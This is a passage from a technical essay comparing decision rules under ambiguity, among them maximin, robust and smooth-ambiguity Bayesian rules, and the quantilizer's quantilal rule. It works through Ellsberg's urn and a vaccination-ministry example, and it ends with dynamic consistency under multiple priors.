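| | Vaccine blocks transmission | Vaccine protects only the vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people first | 50 | 40 |
| Schoolchildren first | 90 | 10 |
| Antiviral drugs | 30 | 60 |

Choosing the drugs is better than vaccinating older people first when p is below 1/2, and vaccinating schoolchildren first is better when p is above 3/7. These ranges cover every p, so vaccinating older people first is not optimal under any prior. By the theorem, some mixture dominates it. One such mixture, which chooses the drugs with probability 2/3 and schoolchildren first with probability 1/3, gives 50 if the vaccine blocks transmission and 43.3 if it doesn't.

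Yet maximin and minimax regret choose older people first when they compare only the three fixed plans. If the ministry can randomise, maximin also rejects it. Choosing schoolchildren first with probability 3/11 and the drugs with probability 8/11 guarantees about 46.4, compared with 40 for older people first. This mixture is also a best choice for a Bayesian with p = 5/11, who values each of the two plans in it at about 46.4.

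So the complete class theorem gives a Bayesian no advantage over someone who uses maximin and is willing to randomise. It shows that a sensible choice fits some prior, but the agent may not believe that prior, and it may change from one decision to the next. The theorem also needs more care when there are infinitely many states. For example, the sample average, the usual estimate of an unknown mean from normally distributed data, is admissible under squared-error loss, but no proper prior makes it the best estimate. It is a limit of Bayesian estimates under wider and wider priors.

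The theorem still has a practical use, because an agent can work out which prior its rule implies and consider whether to accept that prior. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* does this for a statistician who must decide which of two models produced some data. In its example, a rule that recognises the first model 90% of the time implies a prior of 0.68 for that model when both kinds of success count equally. If success with the second model counts half as much, the same rule implies a prior of 0.51.

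### The Bayesian reply to Ellsberg

By these arguments, the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn seem to be either a mistake or a response to something the description leaves out. So8res develops both explanations. He starts from the premise that an agent eventually has to act, and needs its best estimate of the odds to do so, however uncomfortable it is with the number. If someone expects more utility from one option and still refuses it, So8res suspects they are using the word "utility" for the wrong thing.

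Even a slight suspicion about the urn is enough to produce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose a Bayesian agent thinks there is a probability s that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn against it, and otherwise considers black and yellow equally likely. The bet on black then wins with probability (1 − s)/3, against 1/3 for red. The bet on red or yellow wins with probability 2/3 − s/3, against 2/3 for black or yellow. If s is zero, the agent is indifferent within each pair. If s is positive, it prefers the bet on red in the first pair and the bet on black or yellow in the second, as Ellsberg's subjects typically do.

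Larger sacrifices are harder to explain. If a person would still bet on red when its prize is worth only 90% as much as the prize for black, s must be above 0.1. If people can choose black or yellow for themselves after the urn is sealed, a Bayesian must give at least one of those colours a chance of 1/3 or more, so suspicion of this kind can't explain a strict preference for red.

So8res also offers other explanations. Many people would take a certain $1 billion over an even chance of $10 billion because the first billion matters far more to them than the rest. This is ordinary risk aversion, which a Bayesian can share. In the tennis example, the chance of winning the bet is the same for both matches, but the experience of watching them differs. A spectator who has bet on the wrong player in a very uneven match must sit through a long defeat, which is distressing in a way that a bet on a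 close match is not.

These explanations don't apply well to the urn. Risk aversion can't affect a choice between bets with the same two prizes, and a slow defeat can't happen in a single draw. So8res accepts that some ambiguity aversion remains after these explanations are set aside, and suggests that it may be useful as a rule of thumb. For instance, people who are usually overconfident might compensate by planning for inconvenient worlds. A Bayesian would rather correct the overconfidence directly, but that takes a skill many people lack.

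### Contaminated priors

A Bayesian can accept all this and still worry that the prior is wrong. One remedy is to surround the prior P₀ with others. The ε-contamination class contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)P₀ + εQ,

where Q can be any distribution over the states. The agent trusts its own prior with weight 1 − ε and leaves the rest completely open.

In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied how far an agent's conclusions can vary across such a class. For the ministry, suppose P₀ gives blocking a probability of 0.4 and ε = 0.2. The school study then affects the range of p as follows.

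| | Lowest p | p from P₀ | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After a low count | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| After a high count | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Before the study, the range includes 3/7, where the better plan changes, so each plan is better under some priors in the class. After the study, whatever its result, one plan is better under every prior, so the ministry no longer needs to argue about its prior. If the range still included 3/7, the ministry would know that its decision depended on the prior and not on the evidence.

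If the priors disagree and the ministry must decide anyway, it needs a rule. The Γ-minimax rule, the subject of the tutorial chapter *Γ-Minimax*, is maxmin expected utility with the class as its set of priors. For a contamination class, the adversary uses its share ε to put extra probability on the act's worst state, so the score of an act f is

(1 − ε) × E_P₀[u(f)] + ε × min over s of u(f(s)).

This is Ellsberg's compromise with confidence ρ = 1 − ε, if his set contains every distribution. Before the study, putting older people first scores 0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 40 = 43.2, and putting schoolchildren first scores 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 10 = 35.6.

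Berger and Berliner also considered choosing the prior from the class that made the observed data most probable. After a low count this is the most optimistic prior, with p = 0.52, and updating it gives 0.76. This method uses the low count twice, once to select the prior and again to update it, which is a reason for caution when, as here, there is very little data.

A contamination class also admits strange priors, because Q can put all its probability on a state nobody takes seriously. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, instead use a neighbourhood of a benchmark prior and find the best worst-case decision after seeing the data. In the economic models they study, the data leave some quantities undetermined. A larger sample doesn't remove the prior's effect on those quantities, so checking how much the prior matters is especially important.

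### A floor under the average

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, kept a single prior and added a limit on the worst case. They considered only procedures whose maximum risk, or expected loss, exceeds the smallest possible maximum by no more than a chosen amount. Among these they took the procedure with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from experience. In terms of utility, this restricted Bayes rule solves

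max over f of E_P₀[u(f)], subject to min over s of u(f(s)) ≥ v − c,

where v is the highest floor the agent can guarantee and c is how much of that floor it is willing to give up.

Suppose the ministry has seen a low count and now puts p at 2/3, but doesn't fully trust the number. It can use different plans in regions that don't infect each other. If a share x of the regions starts with schoolchildren, the expected utility is 46.7 + 16.7x and the floor is 40 − 30x.

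| Floor given up (c) | Share starting with schoolchildren | Floor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 46.7 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 31 | 51.7 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 25 | 55 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 63.3 |

The floor doesn't depend on the prior. A ministry that chooses c = 9 prevents at least 3,100 admissions in either state, even if its estimate of p is badly wrong. The prior affects only how well the ministry chooses among the options that meet the floor.

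On the same problem, the Γ-minimax rule switches more abruptly. It starts with schoolchildren everywhere when ε is below about 0.36 and with older people everywhere when ε is above that. At the threshold, it is indifferent among all the shares. The restricted rule selects one of these tied options, just as a limit on cost selects one of several quantilizers that a penalty ranks equally. A ministry that knows what minimum it must achieve would probably find the restricted rule's limit easier to set than ε.

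### Smooth ambiguity

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that has no fixed floor and no sharply bounded set. The agent has several models of the world, each with its own probabilities, and gives model i a weight wᵢ. It calculates the act's expected utility Uᵢ under each model, applies an increasing function h to each result and then averages:

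Σ wᵢ × h(Uᵢ).

If h is a straight line, this is the ordinary Bayesian average. If h is concave, so that it rises less and less steeply, a gain under a good model doesn't make up for an equal loss under a bad one. The agent then prefers acts whose expected utility varies little from model to model. In Ellsberg's urn, the number of black balls affects the expected utility of betting on black but not of betting on red. With equal weights on "all black" and "all yellow" for the 60 unknown balls, any strictly concave h produces the usual choices.

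Suppose the ministry has two models of the vaccine, with p = 0.8 in one and p = 0.2 in the other, and gives each a weight of 1/2. Starting with older people has an expected utility of 48 under the first and 42 under the second. Starting with schoolchildren has 74 and 26. Let h(x) = −exp(−κx), where a larger κ means more aversion to ambiguity. To express the result in units of utility, we can find the constant utility that would get the same score:

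V = −(1/κ) × log Σ wᵢ exp(−κUᵢ).

With κ = 0.02, the terms for schoolchildren first are exp(−1.48) = 0.228 and exp(−0.52) = 0.595. Their average is 0.411. The negative logarithm of that average is 0.889, and dividing by 0.02 gives 44.4. The same steps give 44.9 for older people first.

| Aversion κ | Older people first | Schoolchildren first |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
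| 0.02 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| 0.1 | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| No limit | 42 | 26 |

The first row is the Bayesian average, and the last is maxmin expected utility with p between 0.2 and 0.8. The ministry switches from schoolchildren to older people when κ is about 0.018.

It is easy to see why the values approach the worst case. Let m be the lowest of the Uᵢ, and w the weight of the model that gives it. The sum inside the logarithm is at most exp(−κm), because no term can exceed that before weighting. It is also at least w × exp(−κm), the contribution of the worst model alone. Taking logarithms gives

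m ≤ V ≤ m + (1/κ) × log(1/w).

The gap shrinks to zero as κ grows. With w = 1/2 it is at most 0.69/κ, or 0.69 in the row for κ = 1. The same limit holds for more general functions h. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, notes that the rule approaches the minimum over all models with positive weight as h becomes more and more concave.

The exponential version can also be derived from a game against an adversary. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that V is the lowest value the adversary can reach by replacing the weights wᵢ, when a penalty of 1/κ times the KL divergence of the new weights from the old is added to the act's expected utility. The adversary's best weights are proportional to wᵢ exp(−κUᵢ), so it moves weight towards models in which the act does badly. With κ = 0.02, it raises the weight of the pessimistic model from 0.5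 to 0.72 when the act is schoolchildren first, but only to 0.53 when the act is older people first.

### Which of these rules are Bayesian

A strict Bayesian ranks every act by expected utility under one prior and updates that prior by Bayes' rule. An agent that checks a range of priors but decides by its own is still a strict Bayesian. An agent that picks the prior that best fits the data departs from strict Bayesianism, because it uses the same evidence to choose the prior and to update it.

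The Γ-minimax rule with a contamination class is a maxmin rule whose set of priors is built around a single Bayesian prior. It satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms but not the standard independence axiom. The restricted Bayes rule is close to it, because in any one problem where the floor binds, the restricted Bayes solution also solves the contamination problem for some ε. But that ε depends on the options available, and so does the floor, which is set relative to the best available guarantee. A new option can therefore change how the restricted Bayes rule ranks the old ones, which was Chernoff's objection to minimax regret.

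The smooth rule uses a single set of weights, as a Bayesian rule does, but with a concave h it violates the sure-thing principle. It also differs from maxmin expected utility over a fixed set of priors, because its caution depends on the stakes. If an epidemic were ten times as large, every utility would be ten times as large, and a ministry with κ = 0.01 would behave like one with κ = 0.1 in the table. The ministry would switch from schoolchildren to older people, while a maxmin agent's choice would stay the same.

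In many problems, a minimax theorem guarantees that the robust decision is also the best response to the adversary's worst-case prior. The statistician I. J. Good thought that the agent should inspect this prior and judge whether it is reasonable. But the prior depends on the utilities as well as the evidence. In the example with two statistical models, the worst-case prior probability of the first model is 0.5 when both kinds of success count equally and 0.22 when success with the second model counts half as much. The data are the same in both cases, so neither figure can be simply a statement of belief.

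### A prior over priors

An official who can't defend a value for p will find it no easier to defend a weight of 1/2 on each of two models. For a strict Bayesian, adding a prior over priors doesn't change the decision, because only the average value of p matters. Equal weights on p = 0.8 and p = 0.2 lead to the same choices as p = 0.5. The second prior adds caution only when something like a concave h keeps the two priors from being averaged into one.

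Epstein asks why the agent should then be averse to ambiguity in one layer and not in the other. In his thought experiment, the first urn holds one ball marked r and two others marked b or g in an unknown combination. A draw from it decides the contents of a second urn, which always holds one red ball and two others. Those two are one blue and one green if the draw is r, both blue if it is b, and both green if it is g. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji assume in their original axioms that the agent treats bets on the first draw as a Bayesian would. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices when betting on the second urn therefore can't make them when betting on the first.

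Epstein thinks this ranking should be reversed, because the chance of drawing b from the first urn could be zero, while the chance of drawing blue from the second is at least 1/9 (r comes up a third of the time, and a third of the balls are then blue). A defender can treat the contents of the second urn as part of the state, which makes both kinds of bet ordinary acts. But Epstein can then build a similar experiment one level higher, and both sides can repeat these moves indefinitely.

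He also doubts that h measures a stable attitude. Suppose the first urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them marked r, and the agent then learns that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. A bet on blue in the second urn should become more attractive, because the situation is less ambiguous. But the agent still has no reason to favour b over g, and r still marks a third of the balls, so the weights stay at one third each. Only a change in h can explain the new preference. If Epstein is right, nobody can measure an official's κ with urns and then use it to choose a vaccination plan.

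Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their model handles the experiments naturally and that the examples show its advantages over maxmin expected utility. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later removed part of the difficulty by deriving the smooth rule from preferences among ordinary acts alone, with no separate assumption about bets on which model is true.

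The regress is a fair objection to the claim that a second layer removes the need for judgement. It is a much weaker argument for using a set of priors instead, because the agent also has to justify the set's boundaries. An official who allows p = 0.2 but excludes p = 0.19 has made a judgement at least as arbitrary as choosing equal weights.

The weights also matter less to a cautious agent. Suppose the ministry lowers the weight of its pessimistic model from 1/2 to 1/10. The value of starting with schoolchildren rises from 50 to 69.2 for a Bayesian, but only from 26.7 to 28.3 for a cautious agent with κ = 1. The exception is a model with a weight of zero, which doesn't affect the decision however large κ is.

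Denti and Pomatto also examine the case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true model. A weight is then a probability for something the agent could in principle observe, such as how often the vaccine blocks transmission over many outbreaks. The ministry can update that probability using school studies. If it faces a new strain only once, it will have no record of repeated outbreaks, and the weights will be no more reliable than the officials' judgement.

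## Whether the quantilal rule is a form of maximin

The quantilal rule is mathematically a form of maximin, once we describe the agent's problem in a suitable way. Like robust Bayesian rules, it gives the agent the best worst case against an adversary, but the adversary chooses hidden costs instead of probabilities. The maximin description leaves out where the set of possible costs comes from, and that origin is the main reason a quantilal agent behaves so differently from a typical maximin agent.

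### Cost functions as states

Wald's maximin needs acts, states and a utility for each act in each state. The quantilal rule has all three if we count each permitted cost function C as a state. Action a in state C has utility U(a) − ηC(a), and a mixed strategy's utility in that state is the average over its actions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent has no probabilities for the states, so it picks the strategy with the highest minimum utility across them.

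In the example with ten equally common vaccination plans and η = 0.9, the adversary needs only ten states, one for each plan. In each state, the whole budget falls on that plan, which has a hidden cost of 10 and loses 9 units of utility. Every other way of spending the full budget is a mixture of these ten. The table gives the true value of the top four plans when one of them is faulty.

| | Fault in plan 10 | Fault in plan 9 | Fault in plan 8 | Fault in plan 7 |
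|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Plan 8 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| Plan 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −2 |
| All four equally | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

If the fault is in one of the other six plans, the mixture is worth 8.5. Its minimum is therefore 6.25, and no other mixture has a higher minimum. The quantilal strategy is the solution to this ordinary maximin problem.

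The translation also fits maxmin expected utility. In each state, Gilboa and Schmeidler's acts give a lottery with known probabilities, and so does a mixed strategy here. The set of priors contains every distribution over the permitted cost functions. The agent values the mixture because the plans do badly in different states and so hedge one another. Ellsberg's subjects might toss a coin to choose between betting on black and on yellow for the same reason.

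### The least favourable prior

Since this is a finite zero-sum game, the adversary also has an equilibrium strategy, which is a probability distribution over the ten states. Under it, plans 10, 9, 8 and 7 have a fault with probabilities 3.75/9, 2.75/9, 1.75/9 and 0.75/9 (about 0.42, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.08). Plan 10 is then worth 10 − 9 × 3.75/9 = 6.25. Plans 9, 8 and 7 are also worth 6.25, and the remaining plans are worth 6 or less.

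This is the least favourable prior. A Bayesian who held it would be indifferent among the top four plans and so would have no reason to randomise. They would consider choosing plan 10 every time just as good, although it guarantees only 1. The prior therefore explains why any of the top four plans is acceptable, but the reason to mix them equally comes only from the worst-case calculation.

I. J. Good advised inspecting such a prior and judging whether it is reasonable. Under this prior, the plans with the highest scores are the most likely to be overrated, which is plausible, because an error in a plan's favour raises its rank. But the exact probabilities depend on the penalty weight η. If η doubles to 1.8, the probability of a fault in plan 10 falls from 0.42 to 0.31, because the adversary spreads the fault over six plans. This change can't reflect evidence, because the ministry has learned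 nothing about which plan is faulty.

A Bayesian who thinks the fault is equally likely to be in any of the ten plans would choose plan 10, which is worth 9.1 under that prior, while the quantilal mixture is worth 7.6. So if errors are unrelated to scores, the ministry gives up 1.5 in expected value for its guarantee. Maximin is often criticized as too pessimistic for this reason, and the criticism applies to the quantilal rule too.

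The link to a worst-case Bayesian problem extends to sequential decisions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, study agents that maximise any concave function of their occupancy distribution. They prove that the highest achievable score equals the solution of a game in which an adversary chooses a new reward function, incurring a penalty that depends on its choice, and the agent then responds. The agent's original policy is also optimal for the adversary's reward. The result covers the quantilal objective where the baseline visits every state, because the objective is then concave and finite. In this case, the adversary's penalty is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it.

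Husain and colleagues take this as reassurance that a policy trained with a penalty is still optimal, in the ordinary sense, for some reward. That reassurance is limited, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises. Under the adversary's reward, that policy ties with the randomised one, just as plan 10 ties with the mixture.

### Sets of utility functions

We can also leave out the states and describe the agent as having a set of possible utility functions. This is the idea behind infrafunctions, a counterpart to the sets of probability distributions in infra-Bayesianism. An infrafunction gives each mixed strategy ξ the score

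F(ξ) = min over V in the set of E_ξ[V].

With a single utility function, a mixture is optimal only if every action in it is optimal, so the agent never strictly prefers to randomise. With a set of utility functions, it may strictly prefer to, because the worst utility function may differ between actions. An even mixture of two actions therefore scores at least the average of their separate scores. A function with this property for every mixture is concave.

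Conversely, if the options form a compact metric space, as any finite list of actions does, every concave score that never jumps down at a limit is the minimum over some set of utility functions. The set is unique if it must be closed and convex and contain every utility function obtained by raising one of its members. Including these higher functions doesn't change the scores, because they never lower the minimum.

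For the quantilal rule, the set contains every utility function V whose average distance from the proxy U under the baseline is at most η. The agent believes only that its utility function is wrong by a limited amount on average.

This supports calling the rule maximin, but it also makes the label less informative. The geometric mean of several non-negative utility functions is also concave, so it too is a worst case over some set. Yet it is usually used to find a fair bargain between people who want different things, and an agent can maximise it without distrusting anything.

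The same choice can also be explained by several different worst cases. Brekelmans and colleagues compare two common ways to encourage an agent to randomise: a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and a KL penalty for departing from a uniform baseline. The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy. But the adversary in the entropy version can't leave the original reward unchanged, and for Shannon entropy its worst choice never lowers any reward, so the policy is formally "robust" only to improvements. The KL version doesn't have this problem. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour couldn't tell which set of possible rewards it was guarding against.

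### From what the agent knows to what it penalises

The case for a particular worst case therefore has to come from what the agent knows. Different knowledge about the proxy's errors leads to different penalties. Let D(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates action a, and let r(a) = ξ(a)/ζ(a) be the factor by which the agent makes that action more likely than the baseline does. The agent's expected overstatement is then

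E_ξ[D] = E_ζ[r × D].

If the agent knows only that the baseline average of D is at most η, the worst case is η times the largest r. This is the quantilal penalty. If it knows that the baseline average of D² is at most η², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_ζ[r × D] ≤ √E_ζ[r²] × √E_ζ[D²] ≤ η × √(1 + χ²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of ξ from the baseline. The adversary reaches this limit by making D proportional to r. A bounded second moment therefore calls for a penalty on χ². An adversary that concentrates its errors on a rare action now uses up its budget faster, so the agent can safely depart further from the baseline.

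The Ball Theorem for infrafunctions covers both cases. Suppose that the possible utility functions are all those with

(E_ζ|U − V|^p)^(1/p) ≤ η,

for some p of at least 1. This set is called an Lp ball of radius η around U. The lowest expected utility of a strategy ξ is then

E_ξ[U] − η × (E_ζ[r^q])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

ζ(a) × max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1),

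for a suitable threshold b. When p = 1, the exponent is zero, so every action above the threshold keeps its relative probability under the baseline and the agent is a quantilizer. When p = 2, an action's probability is multiplied by the amount it exceeds the threshold. As p grows, the best actions gain more and more of the probability. At p = ∞, no action can be overstated by more than η, the penalty is the same for every strategy, and the agent simply takes the best action that the baseline ever takes.

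A bound on an exponential average leads to a KL penalty. Suppose that the baseline average of exp(βD) is at most 1. Then for any ξ,

βE_ξ[D] − KL(ξ ‖ ζ) = E_ξ[log(exp(βD)/r)] ≤ log E_ζ[exp(βD)] ≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The expected overstatement is therefore at most KL/β, and the adversary reaches this limit with D = (1/β) × log r. The best strategy multiplies each baseline probability by exp(βU) and rescales the results to sum to 1, a rule known as softmax.

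Here are the results for the ten plans, with 1/β also set to 0.9. The last column shows what the same strategy guarantees if the bound of 0.9 on the average holds but the agent's further assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption about D under the baseline | Penalty based on | Best strategy | Guarantee | Guarantee if only the average is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0.9 | Maximum ratio | Top four equally | 6.25 | 6.25 |
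| Root mean square at most 0.9 | χ² | Plans 10, 9 and 8 with probabilities 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 | 7.57 | 4.36 |
| Average of exp(D/0.9) at most 1 | KL | Plan 10 with probability 0.67, plan 9 with 0.22, the rest with 0.11 | 8.29 | 3.47 |
| Never above 0.9 | None needed | Plan 10 | 9.1 | 1 |

The guarantees in the fourth column rise because the assumptions become more favourable, not because one penalty is better than another. A designer who picks a KL penalty because it is easy to compute may unknowingly be relying on an assumption about rare disasters.

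In the KL case, unlike the others, the adversary has to raise some utilities to lower others, because if the average of exp(βD) is at most 1 and D isn't zero everywhere, D must be negative for some actions. Against the softmax strategy for the ten plans, the adversary lowers plans 10 and 9 and raises the other eight until all ten are worth 8.29. In a small grid world that Brekelmans and colleagues simulated, the adversary similarly lowers the reward for stepping towards the goal and raises the reward for stepping towards water. If the proxy only ever overstates utility, the designer can allow the average of exp(βD) to reach some number above 1. The best strategy under the KL bound then stays the same and the guarantee falls, although the true worst case may be milder than this bound suggests.

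Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had already described KL-penalised choice as a game of this kind. They studied an agent with limited resources for planning, which starts from a prior policy and incurs a penalty for each bit of improvement. They showed that such an agent acts as if an imaginary adversary could reduce its payoffs, subject to a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of the reduction. The adversary's best reductions leave the agent indifferent among its choices. The same formula can therefore describe an agent that lacks the resources to plan further and an agent that distrusts its utilities.

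### Two kinds of reference

The argument against calling the rule maximin starts from the baseline, because the quantilal set refers directly to past behaviour. In maxmin expected utility, the set of priors describes the world, and how often people have taken an act matters only as evidence about its results. Suppose a second ministry has the same ten plans, the same model and the same η, but has used plan 10 half the time and split the other half equally among the other nine. Its quantilal strategy is plan 10 with probability 0.9 and plan 9 with probability 0.1, and its guarantee is 8.28.

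The two ministries choose differently because they have different information. Each knows that its own average overstatement is at most 0.9, but this allows plan 10 to be overstated by as much as 9 in the first ministry and by at most 1.8 in the second. The baseline therefore limits which states are possible, much as the known number of red balls limits the contents of Ellsberg's urn. A maxmin agent with the same information would make the same choices.

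A comparison with another family of rules brings out a deeper difference. *Variational preferences*, which *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* credits to Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini (2006), rank an act f by

min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }.

The adversary may choose any probability distribution P over the states, and it minimizes the agent's expected utility plus a penalty c(P), which is usually larger the further P lies from a reference model P₀. If c is zero for every P in some set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility. If c(P) is a constant θ times the KL divergence of P from P₀, the agent has the multiplier preferences of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, which are the exponential form of the smooth rule with θ = 1/κ. The axioms for variational preferences don't determine c, so the agent still has to choose it.

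This formula penalizes the adversary for departing from a model of the world, whereas the quantilal formula, E_ξ[U] − η × max r, penalizes the agent for departing from a way of acting. A ministry with multiplier preferences can therefore adopt a plan that nobody has tried, if the plan does well under its reference model and models close to it. A quantilal ministry making a single choice can't, however good its model is. But a quantilal ministry has no special defence against a wrong transition law in an MDP it treats as known, while a multiplier ministry can protect itself by applying its penalty to that law.

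The contrast is real, but the quantilal rule still has an adversary. The penalty on the agent's policy is the result of the adversary using its budget in the way that is worst for the agent. We can write the rule in terms of the budget, as at the start of this section, or in terms of the penalty, and both formulas give every strategy the same score. The KL-penalised agent also faces an adversary. In Ortega and Lee's version, the adversary is penalised for the costs it chooses, so with cost functions as states the agent has variational preferences. The quantilal rule, whose adversary has a fixed budget, therefore relates to KL-penalised choice as maxmin expected utility relates to multiplier preferences.

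The quantilal rule is distinctive because it allows for errors that can affect one plan but not a nearly identical one, since its adversary chooses hidden costs. An adversary that instead changes the probability of "the vaccine blocks transmission" changes the value of every plan that depends on transmission. This difference is why a quantilal agent often gains by mixing plans, while an agent with uncertain probabilities may gain nothing from it, as in the original vaccination table.

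In some worst-case readings, the set varies with the agent's policy. Brekelmans and colleagues contrast their own set of rewards with one from Derman, Geist and Mannor's work on twice regularised MDPs, in which each action's reward has a separate limit that depends on the policy the agent has chosen. Both sets lead to the same penalised objective, but only a fixed set translates directly into Wald's table of acts and states. The quantilal set is fixed, because the permitted costs depend on the baseline and not on the agent's strategy.

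### The same caps, used in opposite directions

Finance has a rule with the same mathematics as the quantilizer, but applied to the worst outcomes instead of the best. A bank's value at risk is a quantile of its possible losses, such as the loss it will exceed only 5% of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the tail beyond that point. Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, shows that this average is also a worst case. If the tail has probability t, the conditional value at risk is the highest expected loss under any distribution that makes no event more than 1/t times as likely as the bank's own model does.

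The quantilizer is subject to the same caps, with the baseline in place of the bank's model, but it maximizes the average within them instead of minimizing it. For ten equally likely outcomes worth 1 to 10 and a fraction of 0.4, both calculations cover every distribution that gives no outcome a probability above 0.25. The lowest average is 2.5, from the worst four outcomes, and the highest is 8.5, from the best four.

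An agent that values a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes is using maxmin expected utility, with the capped distributions as its set of priors. According to Rockafellar, any risk measure that meets the standard coherence conditions and a continuity condition is likewise a worst-case expectation over a set of distributions. Those conditions closely resemble the properties from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their set of priors.

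If we look only at the capped distributions, the quantilizer seems to be an optimist, because it takes the best one. It can do this because it controls its own choice of action, whereas the bank assumes the worst distribution because it doesn't control which one is true. The quantilizer is cautious in setting the caps, which come from the worst case over hidden costs.

The finance literature also provides a short proof that the quantilal value is the best guarantee. Rockafellar gives a formula for the average of a tail which, applied to the top fraction q of the baseline's actions, becomes

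min over v of { v + (1/q) × E_ζ[max(U − v, 0)] }.

Subtracting the penalty η/q gives the quantilizer's guarantee:

min over v of { v + (1/q) × (E_ζ[max(U − v, 0)] − η) }.

At the quantilal value, the expression in round brackets is zero. The minimum therefore can't be higher than the quantilal value, whatever q is.

### When the draw protects the agent

All these guarantees depend on the order of events, as the penalty kicker's did. In Ortega and Lee's game, the agent chooses its probabilities before the adversary chooses costs. This doesn't lower the guarantee, as long as the adversary doesn't know which plan the agent will draw.

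If the adversary can act after the draw, it puts the full cost on whichever plan is drawn. Every plan then loses 9, so the mixture of the top four is worth 8.5 − 9 = −0.5, while plan 10 alone is worth 10 − 9 = 1. Randomising therefore makes things worse. The agent should maximise U if the plans are equally common under the baseline, and otherwise choose the plan with the highest U(a) − η/ζ(a).

The rule can withstand some reactions to the agent's choice. Suppose that some clinics claim payment for doses they never gave, and that a plan to vaccinate people at home makes this easier. The fraud starts only after the ministry announces the plan, but it is still part of the plan's hidden cost. If the regional offices have used the plan before and met the same fraud, the baseline's average already includes it. The guarantee fails when people react to the agent differently from how they reacted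 to the baseline. For example, a national announcement might attract organised fraud when no single office's choice was large enough to do so, and the criminals could wait to see which plan to exploit.

A hidden flaw in the ministry's model is a safer case. If the model overrates plan 10 because of a mistake in its data, that mistake existed before the draw and won't shift to plan 9 if the ministry draws that plan instead. This is probably the most natural setting for the quantilal rule, as long as nobody can predict the draw and tamper with the scores beforehand.

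Ellsberg's urn raises the same issue for maxmin expected utility. Before an agent tosses a coin to choose between betting on black and yellow, it has a guaranteed 1/3 chance of winning. After the toss, it holds a bet on one colour, whose lowest chance of winning is 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework avoids this difficulty by settling the state before the lottery, so the agent takes the minimum over averages. An agent that evaluates each bet after the toss takes the average of the minimums, which is never higher and often much lower.

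The ministry faces this problem as soon as it has drawn a plan. Suppose it draws plan 7. If it applies the rule again and considers only fixed plans, keeping plan 7 guarantees −2 and switching to plan 10 guarantees 1, so it will want to switch. An official who expects this will see that the draw is pointless, because the ministry will always end up with plan 10 and a guarantee of 1. To get the guarantee of 6.25, the ministry must carry out whichever plan it draws.

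## Learning and keeping to a plan over time

A ministry that draws plan 7 and then wants to switch to plan 10 is failing to keep to its own plan. Even without a lottery, an agent may want to abandon its plan after learning something, including news it foresaw and planned for. An agent that avoids this is dynamically consistent. The formal condition applies to any two plans that do the same thing today. If the agent will find the first plan at least as good as the second tomorrow, whatever it learns overnight, it must also find the first at least as good today.

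A Bayesian who updates by Bayes' rule meets this condition, so the ministry could decide in advance what to do after each result of its school study. Conversely, Epstein and Schneider (2003) note in *Recursive multiple-priors* that an agent with expected-utility preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent only if it updates by Bayes' rule.

### A reversal at the urn

A maxmin agent that updates each of its priors by Bayes' rule can fail the test on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Epstein and Schneider let the probability of black, b, range from 1/6 to 1/2. Someone draws a ball and, before showing it, announces whether it is yellow.

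If the ball isn't yellow, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 2/5 and 2/3, and black a probability between 1/3 and 3/5. The table shows each bet's lowest chance of winning.

| | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| If the ball is yellow | 1 | 1 |
| If the ball is not yellow | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The agent at first prefers the bet on black or yellow. After either announcement, it finds the bet on red or yellow at least as good, and strictly better if the ball isn't yellow. The prize on yellow had hedged the bet on black. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the hedge is worthless and the agent is left with a bet on black at unknown odds.

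An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid the announcement. If it hears the announcement and can still change its bet, it will end up with red or yellow, which has a floor of 1/2 by its present standard. If it doesn't hear it, it keeps a bet with a floor of 2/3. It would therefore give up as much as a sixth of the prize to stay ignorant. A Bayesian would pay to avoid free information only if having it changed how other people behave.

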